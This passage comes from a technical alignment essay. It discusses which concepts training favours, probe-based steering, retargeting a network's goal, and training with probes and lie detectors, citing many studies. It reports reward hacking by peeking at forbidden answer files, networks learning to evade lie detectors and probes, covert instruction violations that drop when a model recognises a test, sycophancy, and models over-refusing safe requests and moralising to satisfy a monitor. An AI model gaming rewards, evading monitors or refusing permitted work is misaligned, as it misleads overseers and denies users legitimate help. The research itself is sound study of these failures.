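With made-up values of N = 1,000,000, e = 0.001 and q = 0.6, there are 1,000 conflict cases. The graders favour the target in 400 and the proxy in 600, so the net pressure towards the target is −200 episodes. A network that always served the target would satisfy the graders in 999,400 episodes, compared with 999,600 for one that always served the proxy.

The sign of the pressure depends only on q. If q falls to 0.4, the pressure becomes +200. If q stays at 0.6, ten times as much training makes the pressure −2,000, so more feedback of the same quality makes the problem worse. Barnett's point about specification is relevant because a better judge of outcomes could lower q even if the judge has no motivations of its own.

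The other 999,000 episodes may also favour one concept, although the sum treats them as neutral because target and proxy earn the same reward in them. Suppose that training in these episodes strengthens the network's reliance on whichever concept is easier to connect to its behaviour, and that this is the target in 50.1 per cent of them and the proxy in 49.9 per cent. The difference is 0.2 per cent of 999,000, or 1,998 episodes, which far outweighs the −200. An equally small advantage for the proxy would decide the outcome in the proxy's favour. The claim that values are easy to connect to decisions therefore supports the optimist's case more than it might seem to. But once a network behaves well in these episodes, training has little left to correct in them, and the remaining errors are concentrated in the conflict cases. The episodes with equal rewards probably matter most early in training,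 and the conflict cases later.

Wentworth relies on something similar. He hopes for feedback that is good enough for the network to learn that human values predict it well, but too noisy for the network to learn how the graders decide. The network would then use its model of human values in place of a model of the graders. He admits that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the network encodes values simply, which he thought 70 per cent likely. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall estimate was about 10 per cent.

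Even a large positive sum wouldn't rule out deceptive alignment, because a network that pursues the target only as a means to another goal gets the same reward in every episode as one that pursues it for its own sake.

### Whether the difficulty depends on the target

If the third premise is the weak one, it might be weaker for some targets than for others. Truth, user intent and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction, including shutdown) seem more modest targets than human values as a whole.

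Soares thinks the choice of target is the smaller part of the problem. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he describes the first powerful AIs as a tangle of mechanisms with no separate place for a goal. He thinks what such a system ends up doing depends on how it resolves its internal tensions over time. His example is building an AI that maximises diamonds. Diamonds are far simpler than human values, yet he thinks we wouldn't know how to build one. People have proposed training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but he is asking for a system that keeps pursuing them under pressure, including after it has reflected on its own aims.

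The pressure sum also supports this conclusion. If the proxy is "whatever the graders will reward", the graders favour it in every conflict by definition, so q is 1 and the sum becomes −N·e. This is negative for every target unless the graders never make mistakes. Changing the target can change how often they make mistakes, but it can't make the sum positive.

The opposing argument is that if graders hardly ever err about a target, the pressure to please them may be too small to matter, and the model may come to be motivated by whichever concept is easier to connect. Against simpler proxies, such as the user's approval, q can also fall below one half. Nobody seems to have measured e or q for any of these targets, so the table uses invented values to show how they might differ. N is again 1,000,000.

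| Target | e | q | Net pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, on questions an atlas can settle | 0.01 | 0.1 | +8,000 |
| Truth, on questions graders can't check | 0.01 | 0.6 | −2,000 |
| User intent, graded by a flawed test program | 0.005 | 0.8 | −3,000 |
| Corrigibility | 0.0001 | 0.1 | +80 |
| Human values as a whole | 0.02 | 0.55 | −2,000 |

Developers can produce as many conflict cases as they want for checkable facts and grade them correctly. How well user intent can be graded depends largely on the grader. Users can often say whether they got what they wanted, but a test program rewards anything that passes. For corrigibility, graders can easily see whether a system stopped when told to, but ordinary episodes seldom give the system anything to gain by refusing, so there are few conflict cases to learn from. Human values as a whole include questions on which graders disagree and situations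 that none of them has imagined.

A target can also be simple to state even when its content is complex. "What the user wants", for example, refers to the user's wants without listing them. In the 2023 exchange, Soares guessed that this kind of indirection is the right answer to the complexity of values, but he warned that pointing a system at careful people could lead to a very different outcome from pointing it at its own imperfect model of them.

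The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Soares wants an aim that survives in a mind much more capable than ours, while the table concerns which habits training favours in the meantime. The target very likely affects those habits, since a grader with an atlas makes far fewer mistakes than one without. An experiment could test whether anything else about the target matters by training copies of one network on different targets with the same e and q. If the copies served their targets equally often in new conflict cases, the differences between targets would come from the grading. If not, some concepts would be easier to connect to behaviour than others.

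Targets also differ in how accurately a system has to hit them. Carlsmith accepts that an AI optimising the whole future for slightly wrong values could produce a world that is worthless to us, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. He would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject any option to act against human control. He thinks their motives could be quite strange as long as they reject those options whenever they actually arise. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture.

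Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better near-term goal, but they expect it to fail as well. A system with almost any other aim has something to gain from avoiding correction, so corrigibility conflicts with nearly every other motive the system might have, while truth conflicts with fewer. Carlsmith concedes part of this, since a system that rejects the options it recognises as forbidden may still find a harmful one that it doesn't count as forbidden. He is more hopeful than they are that the approach could work, but he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the strange motives of AIs smarter than people.

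## Correcting the output while the network runs

If a network encodes the right answer but outputs a wrong one, a developer could correct the computation as it runs, without changing the weights. When the error is a constant offset, adding one number to the logit margin may be enough. Otherwise, the developer can change the activations, in the hope that the information a probe can read will affect the output.

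### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early attempt to correct a model's output while it runs, using LLaMA-7B. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations was 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at writing true answers. Part of this gap comes from comparing two different tasks, since the probe could get about half right by guessing, and written answers have no such baseline.

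To close the gap, they took these steps:

1. Join each question to a true or false answer, run the text through the model and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the data and test it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
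4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that runs from its average output for false answers to its average for true ones. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. While the model writes, shift the output x of each chosen head at every token:

x′ = x + ασθ

Li and colleagues tried various settings on a small share of the questions and chose K = 48 and α = 15. This shifts each chosen head's activation by fifteen times its usual spread, which is a very large change.

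A stronger push makes the answers more truthful, but it also makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as true. The researchers therefore multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. Dividing the product by the truthfulness score shows roughly what happened to informativeness. (Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA with instruction training, and all figures are percentages.)

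| Model | Truthful before | Truthful after | Informative before | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 49.1 | 97 | 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 66.6 | 99 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 88.6 | 93 | 84 |

Most of the gain therefore does not come from the model declining to answer. But putting example answers in the prompt made LLaMA-7B equally truthful (49.5 per cent) without making its answers less informative. On three other question sets, where the model only had to rank given answers, the intervention added 1.5 to 4.7 points.

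The intervention adds the same vector whatever the question is. If the later layers were linear, this would add a constant to the margin between any two words, like moving a threshold. Real layers aren't linear, so the vector can do more than that. But it contains no information about the question, so it can only change how the model uses what it already encodes.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

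Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested several corrections on a task where errors could be fatal. Doctors had judged that 144 of the 400 patient messages and case descriptions contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 per cent. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked hazardous cases above benign ones with an AUC of 0.982.

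In the table, "fixed" means hazards that the model missed before the correction and caught after it, and "lost" means the reverse.

| Correction | Fixed | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts raised | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
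| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The three rows about concepts come from another model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. Switching the hazard concepts off fixed about as many errors as raising them, and switching off random concepts fixed more. The changes therefore seem to have disturbed the model without giving it any information about hazards.

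With the sparse autoencoder, Basu and colleagues set twenty hazard features to the level they usually have when the model catches a hazard. This changed nothing, which they attribute to later layers compensating. But about 1,455 features were active at each token, so changing twenty may have been too little.

The steering direction was the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 1, it did no better than a random direction. At higher strengths, it fixed more errors than it caused, though about three quarters of the missed hazards were still missed. However, Basu and colleagues counted new errors only among the hazards. A model that called every message an emergency would fix all 79 misses and cause no errors by this count, so some of the gain may come from the model calling more messages emergencies, whether or not they are.

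### How large the gap is

Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45 per cent from the probe's 98 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does. This figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from subtracting the share of hazards caught, which depends heavily on a threshold, from an AUC, which doesn't.

Other comparisons give different gaps. The probe classified 96 per cent of all cases correctly and the model 70 per cent, a difference of 26 points. If the probe raised as many false alarms as the model, which flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases, it would catch about 97 per cent of hazards, 52 points more than the model. This estimate assumes that the probe's scores for hazardous and benign cases follow normal curves of equal width.

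A misplaced threshold could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The model missed over half the hazards. If its answers came from a score as good as the probe's, with a threshold that was too strict, it would have raised almost no false alarms, but it raised 40. Under the same assumption about normal curves, its answers behave like a score with an AUC of only 0.73. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would catch about 67 per cent of the hazards but flag 33 per cent of the benign cases.

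*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates poor estimates from poor thresholds more directly. It asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is k times as bad as a false alarm, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 10 per cent when k = 9. If the model estimates 30 per cent but recommends sending the patient home, its estimate is high enough to justify emergency care, but its recommendation is consistent only with a k below 2.4.

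The scoring in the triage study also inflated the gap. Basu and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", and so missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share of hazards caught to 72.9 per cent, so about half of the hazards first scored as missed had been caught. The researchers argue that this flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But they built the steering direction from the same flawed labels, so it may partly encode how the model phrases its advice, and steering could change only the phrasing and still be scored as a fix.

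The probe's score may be inflated too. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A classifier that only told doctor-written cases from real messages would reach an AUC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe already scored 0.96 at the lowest layer, before the model had done much processing. The model misses some hazards, but the probe is weak evidence that it had recognised the ones it missed.

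### Directions that read and directions that change

Marks and Tegmark's experiments showed that a direction can be good for detecting truth but poor for steering. Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, t + n and n, where t stands for truth as before and n varies widely for unrelated reasons, such as sentence length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves t, so its direction is (1, −1). The averages for true and false statements differ only in the first number, so the difference between them points along (1, 0).

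The effect of a push depends on the later layers. If they add the two numbers, a push along (1, −1) leaves the total unchanged, while a push along (1, 0) raises it. The probe's direction depends on which variation it has to cancel to sort the cases, and the later layers may not cancel the same variation.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

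w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction corrects for that variation, as a good probe does, and as λ grows it approaches Δμ. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

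In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. But when used to steer the models towards true answers, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. Li and colleagues had seen a similar difference in LLaMA-7B. Steering with the probe's weights raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent, while steering with the difference between averages raised it to 42.3 per cent.

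The effect of steering also depends on where it is applied. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that the whole activation was usually the easiest place to read from, but steering worked best on the output of the MLP step. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a probe on Gemma-2-2B was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect. Steering worked where the logit lens already gave the right answer. Steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while doing so at layer 13 had no effect. Steering at such a late layer may do little more than supply the word "Paris", so its success doesn't show that the model's representation of the world has changed.

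Adding a direction that detects a problem can even make the problem worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about invented places, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe separated invented from real places perfectly, but adding the difference between their average activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. That difference was nearly at right angles to a direction that produces refusals. Galeone and colleagues caution that such angles don't predict whether steering will work, because two directions that both detected invented places were also nearly at right angles to each other.

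Steering sometimes fails to correct a model's errors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, and steering along the general direction of correct answers lowered it by 12.1 points. Liu argues that the decodable signal is entangled with computation the model needs. The probe was also weak, with 71.6 per cent accuracy compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common class. Taking a majority vote over ten answers, however, raised accuracy by 7.4 points without access to activations.

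Changing the text can also be more effective than changing the activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), inserting a single suggested action into an agent's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred.

### What a successful correction proves

A successful push shows that changing this signal, at this layer and with this strength, changes the output. It doesn't show that the signal normally has that much influence, since a strong enough push on t also changed the output of toy network A.

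Successful steering also does not show that the model has recovered the truth. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "I don't know" on questions about little-known facts, which mostly changed whether the models answered rather than what they took the answer to be. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when the models had given those answers inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points when they had repeated them consistently. When a model had answered a question correctly in another attempt, steering corrected only 3 to 11 per cent of its wrong answers to that question, about as many as a random push did.

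Even a perfect correction wouldn't show that the network pursues the concept. Suppose a developer attaches a probe for t to network A and adds 4t to its score, changing it from t + 3u to 5t + 3u. A's answers are now true in all four cases, including the two conflict cases. When the developer switches the correction off, A goes back to giving users the answers they want to hear, because the added weight on truth came from outside the network.

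### Whether a permanent correction would be enough

One might reply that the correction can stay on permanently. Li and colleagues point out that because their push is constant, a developer can write it into the model's bias terms, the constants a layer adds whatever its input. They released a model edited this way. If such a model's answers were reliably true, its users would have little reason to care which part of it made them so.

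For some tasks, such as formatting, correcting the output is enough, and the model doesn't need to be motivated by the concept. Gemma 2-2B wraps data in unwanted formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues used a single direction to remove these marks from every test answer, and all the answers remained correct.

The reply is less convincing for truth and user intent, because a correction that works in tests can fail when the rival motive gets stronger. In the corrected network A, approval still determines the answer once its strength exceeds 5/3. This improves on the original threshold of 1/3, but the rival motive remains, and the developer has to guess how strong it will become. A stronger push adds a safety margin but can damage other answers, as the extra "no comment" outputs show.

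A constant written into the weights also differs from adding 4t, because it doesn't change with the facts. A correction that follows the truth needs a probe to estimate it in each case, so it is only as good as that probe, including on questions for which nobody has labels. The correction's effect can also vary from case to case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that steering works poorly, and moves more cases the wrong way, when the examples used to compute the vector point in different directions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) adjusts the strength for each case, but someone still has to choose the direction.

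Correcting what a model says may also leave its actions unchanged. A coding assistant with a reliable correction for truth could still delete the user's failing tests, though it would admit having done so. A correction for intent would have to act before the deletion, and its probe would have to detect, in a project outside its training data, that the user needed the tests.

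## Making the concept govern what the network does

Correcting a network while it runs doesn't change its priorities. To change them, researchers have proposed editing the network's goal directly and have tried using readings of its activations during training.

### Redirecting a search

Wentworth, who made the case for alignment by default, suggests a more deliberate use of natural abstractions in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which the network has a usable concept of whatever we want it to serve. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network, a procedure that takes a description of a goal and looks for a way to reach it.

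His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, compares such a search to route-finding. The same procedure can find a route between any two points on a map. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can call itself to find the stretch from Los Angeles to Sacramento. If you change the destination, it finds a route to the new one.

The edit has three steps:

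1. Find the network's concept for the alignment target, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept is its goal.

The developer would change only the outermost call, because the network still has to set itself subgoals. If the edit worked, it would no longer matter which concept the rewards had favoured. The late version of o3, for example, seemed to refer to its picture of the grader when choosing what to do, and the edit would replace that with its picture of the user. Someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also guesses that user intention is easier to express in a network's own concepts than human values are.

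Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems we care about will contain such a search. A network can't compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 operations. If it compares ten, most of the selection happens when it generates those ten, and redirecting the comparison may not change how it generates them. Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the start and exit are. Shah agreed that a network could work this way but still expected most of its skill to be specific to its training.

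Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. You could change its search to collect as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its endgame tables are all designed for winning, so it would be slow and clumsy at the new goal. Redirecting a specialised network might similarly leave it with the intended goal but poor skills for achieving it.

There is little evidence so far that language models have a single place where a goal could be swapped. Adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations changed which task it chose, but deleting the vector had little effect on the choice. Larger models might be organised differently. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of this research agenda, estimates that only one to ten researchers work on the agenda full-time.

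The other assumption may fail because the concept is too fuzzy. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an 18th-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The concern behind the question is real, but "soul" is a poor match for it. Similarly, a network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. A search aimed at that concept might behave well at first. But once the network learns finer distinctions, several of them could fit the old concept, and the edit doesn't determine which one the network will follow. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that retargeting will take more effort the less closely a network's concepts match ours.

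*The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggests redirecting the network at every training step, so that the concept becomes sharper as the network comes to rely on it. But then the developers need a good specification of the target to train on, and the edit was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Giving "human flourishing" a high value

Steven Byrnes has a related plan for a different kind of system. He expects future AI to resemble the brain as he understands it, with one part that thinks of plans and another that assigns each thought a value. In a simple version, the value of a thought is a weighted average over the concepts in it:

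V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is the value of the first concept and a₁ is its share of the thought. Byrnes imagines someone whose idol declares that the moon is awesome. Suppose that the idea of buying a moon poster is half about the moon and half about posters, and that both concepts start with a value of 0. If the moon's value rises to 10, the value of the idea rises to 5. Any plan involving the moon becomes more attractive, although nobody has said which plans to prefer.

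Byrnes would do the same to an AI. Once it has learned about the world from human language and video, the developers would find the activations for "human flourishing" and give them a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero. He says he has no strong reason to think this wouldn't lead to a good future, but he doesn't claim to know that it would.

The developers might choose activations that encode the wrong concept. One way to find the activations is to let the AI watch videos and record what becomes active when a character says "human flourishing". But those activations might encode "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", and the AI would then value plans that get people to say the phrase. Byrnes would therefore study when the candidate activations occur and what they connect to. A good check would include scenes in which people thrive without anyone mentioning it,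 and scenes in which someone reads out the phrase while people are miserable. Activations that appear only in the second kind of scene are the wrong ones.

This search is even harder for corrigibility. The developers need a concept like "I am being sincerely helpful", which they could record only while the AI was being sincere. They can't tell from its behavior whether it is sincere, since an AI with other aims might act the same way.

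Setting everything else to zero would also leave the AI with no reason to charge its battery unless it worked out each time how this served human flourishing. Byrnes would let useful steps regain some value through learning, but the AI might then pursue those steps for their own sake. The edit also has to happen after the AI understands the concept but before it can resist the change. Today's language models have no obvious part that stores a value for each concept, so the plan can't be applied to them directly.

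### Rewards from internal readings

Developers can also use a concept in training without finding a goal to edit. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt stated only a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the instructions told the model not to read it. A model that solved the problem on attempt n earned

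r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and one that failed earned nothing. Peeking at the file therefore paid well. There was also an honest route to full reward, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could discover this.

The researchers changed the reward as follows:

1. Find a direction for the forbidden behaviour. One version was a probe trained to tell forbidden from permitted actions, and another was the difference between average activations for hacks and for correct solutions in other programming tasks.
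2. For each run, take the highest reading along this direction.
3. Compare it with the other runs in a group of 32. The result, s, is the number of standard deviations by which the run lies above the group's average.
4. Replace the reward r with r − λs, where λ is at most 0.4.

Suppose λ is 0.4. If a run peeks and solves the problem at once, a reading one standard deviation above average lowers its reward from 1 to 0.6. If an honest run needs two attempts, a reading one standard deviation below average raises its reward from 0.9 to 1.3, so it now earns more than the run that peeked.

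Under ordinary training, peeking rose from about 15 per cent of runs to 100 per cent within ten updates. The table compares the results, in per cent. It includes a test on chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The models had no training on chess.

| Training | Peeking, arithmetic | Solved honestly, arithmetic | Peeking, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
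| Before training | about 15 | | 30 | 26 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Shaped by the model's own readings | near 0 | 96–98 | at most 0.4 | 48–60 |
| Shaped by a separate, frozen model's readings | near 0 | 96–98 | at most 0.4 | 71 |

A penalty along a random direction did nothing to stop the peeking. Discarding every run that peeked worked in only one of three attempts.

The chess result is more impressive than the arithmetic one. By the end of the arithmetic training, the shaped models solved nearly every problem without the file, so they had little to gain from it. In chess, they almost never looked at the file even though they failed on 29 to 52 per cent of the puzzles.

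But the chess task offered the same kind of temptation, a file that contains the answer. The models may have learned to avoid answer files regardless of what the user wants. An experimenter could test this by giving the model permission to read the file. A model that serves the user should then open it, since this is the quickest way to do the job, while a model that simply avoids answer files would still leave it closed.

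The best chess result also came from the version in which a second model read the text the first had written. The developers rewarded the first model for its visible behavior, as judged by the second model's activations, so they didn't need to look inside the model they were training.

### Penalising dependence on approval

The penalty for peeking concerns what a network does. Fel and colleagues also penalised what its output depends on. If s(h) is the network's score for an answer, v is the direction of an unwanted concept and ∇s is the list of rates at which the score changes with each number in h, then one such penalty is

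(∇s·v)²

Toy network A's score is t + 3u, where t stands for truth and u for the user's approval. The score changes with u at a rate of 3, and the penalty is 9. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the coefficient of u, and a probe could still read u afterwards.

The researchers first tested this on an image classifier that had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 per cent. Penalties on the background direction at the last layer raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. The researchers had found that direction by placing 64 birds on both backgrounds, which separated bird from background in a way the training data did not.

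The next test used OLMo 3, a language model that becomes markedly more sycophantic during preference training. The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model acting as judge found fewer than 1 per cent of the examples sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples hardly helped. Penalising the preference margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction kept the model about as sycophantic as it had been before preference training, while it still gained the abilities the training was meant to teach. The version of the penalty that worked multiplies the margin's rate of change by the reading along v, then squares the product. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

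The test measured how often a model changed a factual answer after the user called it wrong. A model that ignored valid corrections would also do well on it.

Weakening a rival motive doesn't create the intended one, either. Removing u from t + 3u leaves t, so network A would become truthful, but only because it already gave truth some weight. A network whose score was 3u would have no basis for its answers after the same change.

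### Learning to satisfy the probe

The main objection to all such training is that a network may learn to lower the probe's reading without giving up the behaviour. It can do this by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. If the behaviour is still rewarded, the reward favours this change over giving the behaviour up.

How the reading enters the training makes a large difference. Let c be the penalty for a text and π the probability that the network writes it. The average penalty then changes with the network's weights in two ways:

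∇E[c] = E[c·∇log π] + E[∇c]

The first term changes which texts the network writes, and the second changes the probe's reading of a given text. If developers only subtract the penalty from the reward, only the first term applies. If they also pass the error signal back through the probe, the second term directly adjusts the activations that the probe reads.

In the arithmetic game, the original probe at first distinguished forbidden from permitted actions with 98 per cent accuracy (chance is 50). After 150 updates with the error signal passing through the probe, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent, compared with 87 to 90 per cent in the other versions. A new linear probe trained on the altered activations was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in every version, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

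Peeking stayed near zero even where the original probe had failed, so a broken probe doesn't prove hidden misconduct. However, a developer relying on that probe might not notice if the peeking came back. Training a new probe requires labelled examples, which the researchers had because they knew which runs had opened the file, but which a developer would not have for deception that nobody has discovered.

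A second experiment by Fel and colleagues shows that keeping the probe intact isn't enough. They trained Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers, with a frozen copy of the model supplying the readings. Its harmfulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. But the models trained this way refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. With longer training, they wrote moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. The network was satisfying the reading through its text while its activations stayed much as they were. (When training passed through the probe instead, the probe's AUC eventually fell to 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.)

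The bird classifier shows how a network can keep encoding a concept despite a penalty. When the researchers penalised a fixed direction, the network began to encode the background along a different one, so they recomputed the direction every 100 steps. In some versions, the information disappeared from the layer. In others, the researchers had erased it so that linear probes could not find it, but a more flexible probe still could, and later layers made it linearly decodable again.

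They also analysed a small linear model in which no information can pass along the old direction. A new encoding starts to grow at once, at a rate proportional to

E(δx)

where x is the unwanted feature and δ is the network's remaining error. As long as the feature would help to reduce the error, training rebuilds it. Applied to truth and approval, this suggests that training will keep restoring a network's use of approval for as long as approval predicts reward.

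### When lie detectors produce honesty

Lie detectors put the objection to a direct test. In 2025, Chris Cundy and a co-author added one to preference training, using simulated raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector had flagged it. Whether lying pays in such a set-up depends on how often the detector catches it. If an undetected lie earns g more than the truth, a detected one earns c less, and the detector catches a share p of lies, then lying pays when

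(1 − p)g > pc, or p < g/(g + c)

If g equals c, the detector has to catch more than half of the lies. But the average catch rate matters less than the rate for the lies a network can find. If a detector catches 90 per cent of ordinary lies but only 20 per cent of one unusual kind, the network still gains on average by telling the unusual kind.

The experimental results fit this. In reinforcement learning, where the network tries out its own answers, it could learn to evade the detector and deceive in over 85 per cent of cases. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. With DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers and so gives the network less room to discover new lies, deception stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

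Taufeeque and colleagues reported a similar split in 2026, on coding tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. Some models learned to add a justification for the cheat, which kept the deception detector from flagging it. Training produced honest models when it combined a large enough penalty for detected deception with a strong constraint keeping the model close to its original version. Honesty seems to result when ways of evading the detector are hard to find and the constraint discourages the model from moving towards them. This is less reassuring for more capable models, which can explore more kinds of lie.

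### Keeping the readings out of training

Some developers avoid the problem by never using probe scores as a direct training signal, which removes the most obvious way for a model to learn to evade the probes. Anthropic states that it followed this practice for Claude Mythos 5. Some indirect pressure could remain if developers change the training whenever a probe flags a problem, since they would then keep whatever the probes miss.

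Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, also kept their monitors out of training, and used them to steer Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on coding tasks. Many of the tasks had faulty tests that only a hack could pass. For a direction v of length 1 that points towards hacking, their cap changes the activation to

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

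If the threshold τ is 2, the cap subtracts 3v when the reading v·h is 5 and changes nothing when the reading is 1.5. This makes the cap gentler than shifting every activation by the same amount.

| Intervention | Hacked the faulty tasks (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Capping | 3 or less |
| Adding a vector optimised against hacking | 0 |
| A list of principles in the prompt | 2 |

Capping had no significant effect on how many ordinary problems the model solved. The model solved 82 per cent of them with the optimised vector and 75 per cent without any intervention. The steering also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language, after the researchers reset its strength using 91 examples. All of these results come from one model.

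### Honest reports and written principles

A developer can also reward a network for honesty without penalising it for what it admits. In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession" stating whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a hack did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

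This is useful to developers, who learn about hacks they would have missed. But it is weak evidence of a motive, because the design removes the conflict between truth and reward, so a network motivated only by reward should confess too. The user may still receive the hacked answer, along with an accurate description of it.

Training on written principles tries to change a model's behaviour directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to recall and reason, before acting, about a set of rules against secretly breaking its instructions. Across 26 kinds of test, most unlike the training, the rate of covert violations fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that it commits fewer violations when it recognises this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

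Meek and colleagues got the 2 per cent by putting a list of principles in the prompt, without any training. METR's shorter instructions fell far short of stopping the original o3 from planning hacks, but the models and tasks differ, so the longer list may not explain the different results. Meek and colleagues expect such prompts to become less effective in long conversations, and found that an adversarial prompt may undo most of the benefit.

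Honest reports work best when the network isn't penalized for telling the truth, whereas written principles have to hold even when it is. Following principles under that pressure is closer to what a motive requires, but it is also harder to verify, because a network can recite a rule in its reasoning just to satisfy whoever reads it.

### A standard of success

To show that a concept governs what a network does, a method should pass four tests:

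- **New conflict cases.** The network serves the concept in kinds of conflict that its training didn't include. Otherwise it may have learned only those cases.
- **Stronger temptations.** It does so when the rival offers more than it ever did in training. Toy network C stopped answering truthfully once approval was strong enough.
- **No outside correction.** It does so without steering, reminders or a penalty for detected misconduct.
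- **Persistence.** It still does so after further training for other purposes.

The table applies these tests to the methods that researchers have tried. A dash means that the results above give no answer.

| Method | New conflict cases | Stronger temptations | No outside correction | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
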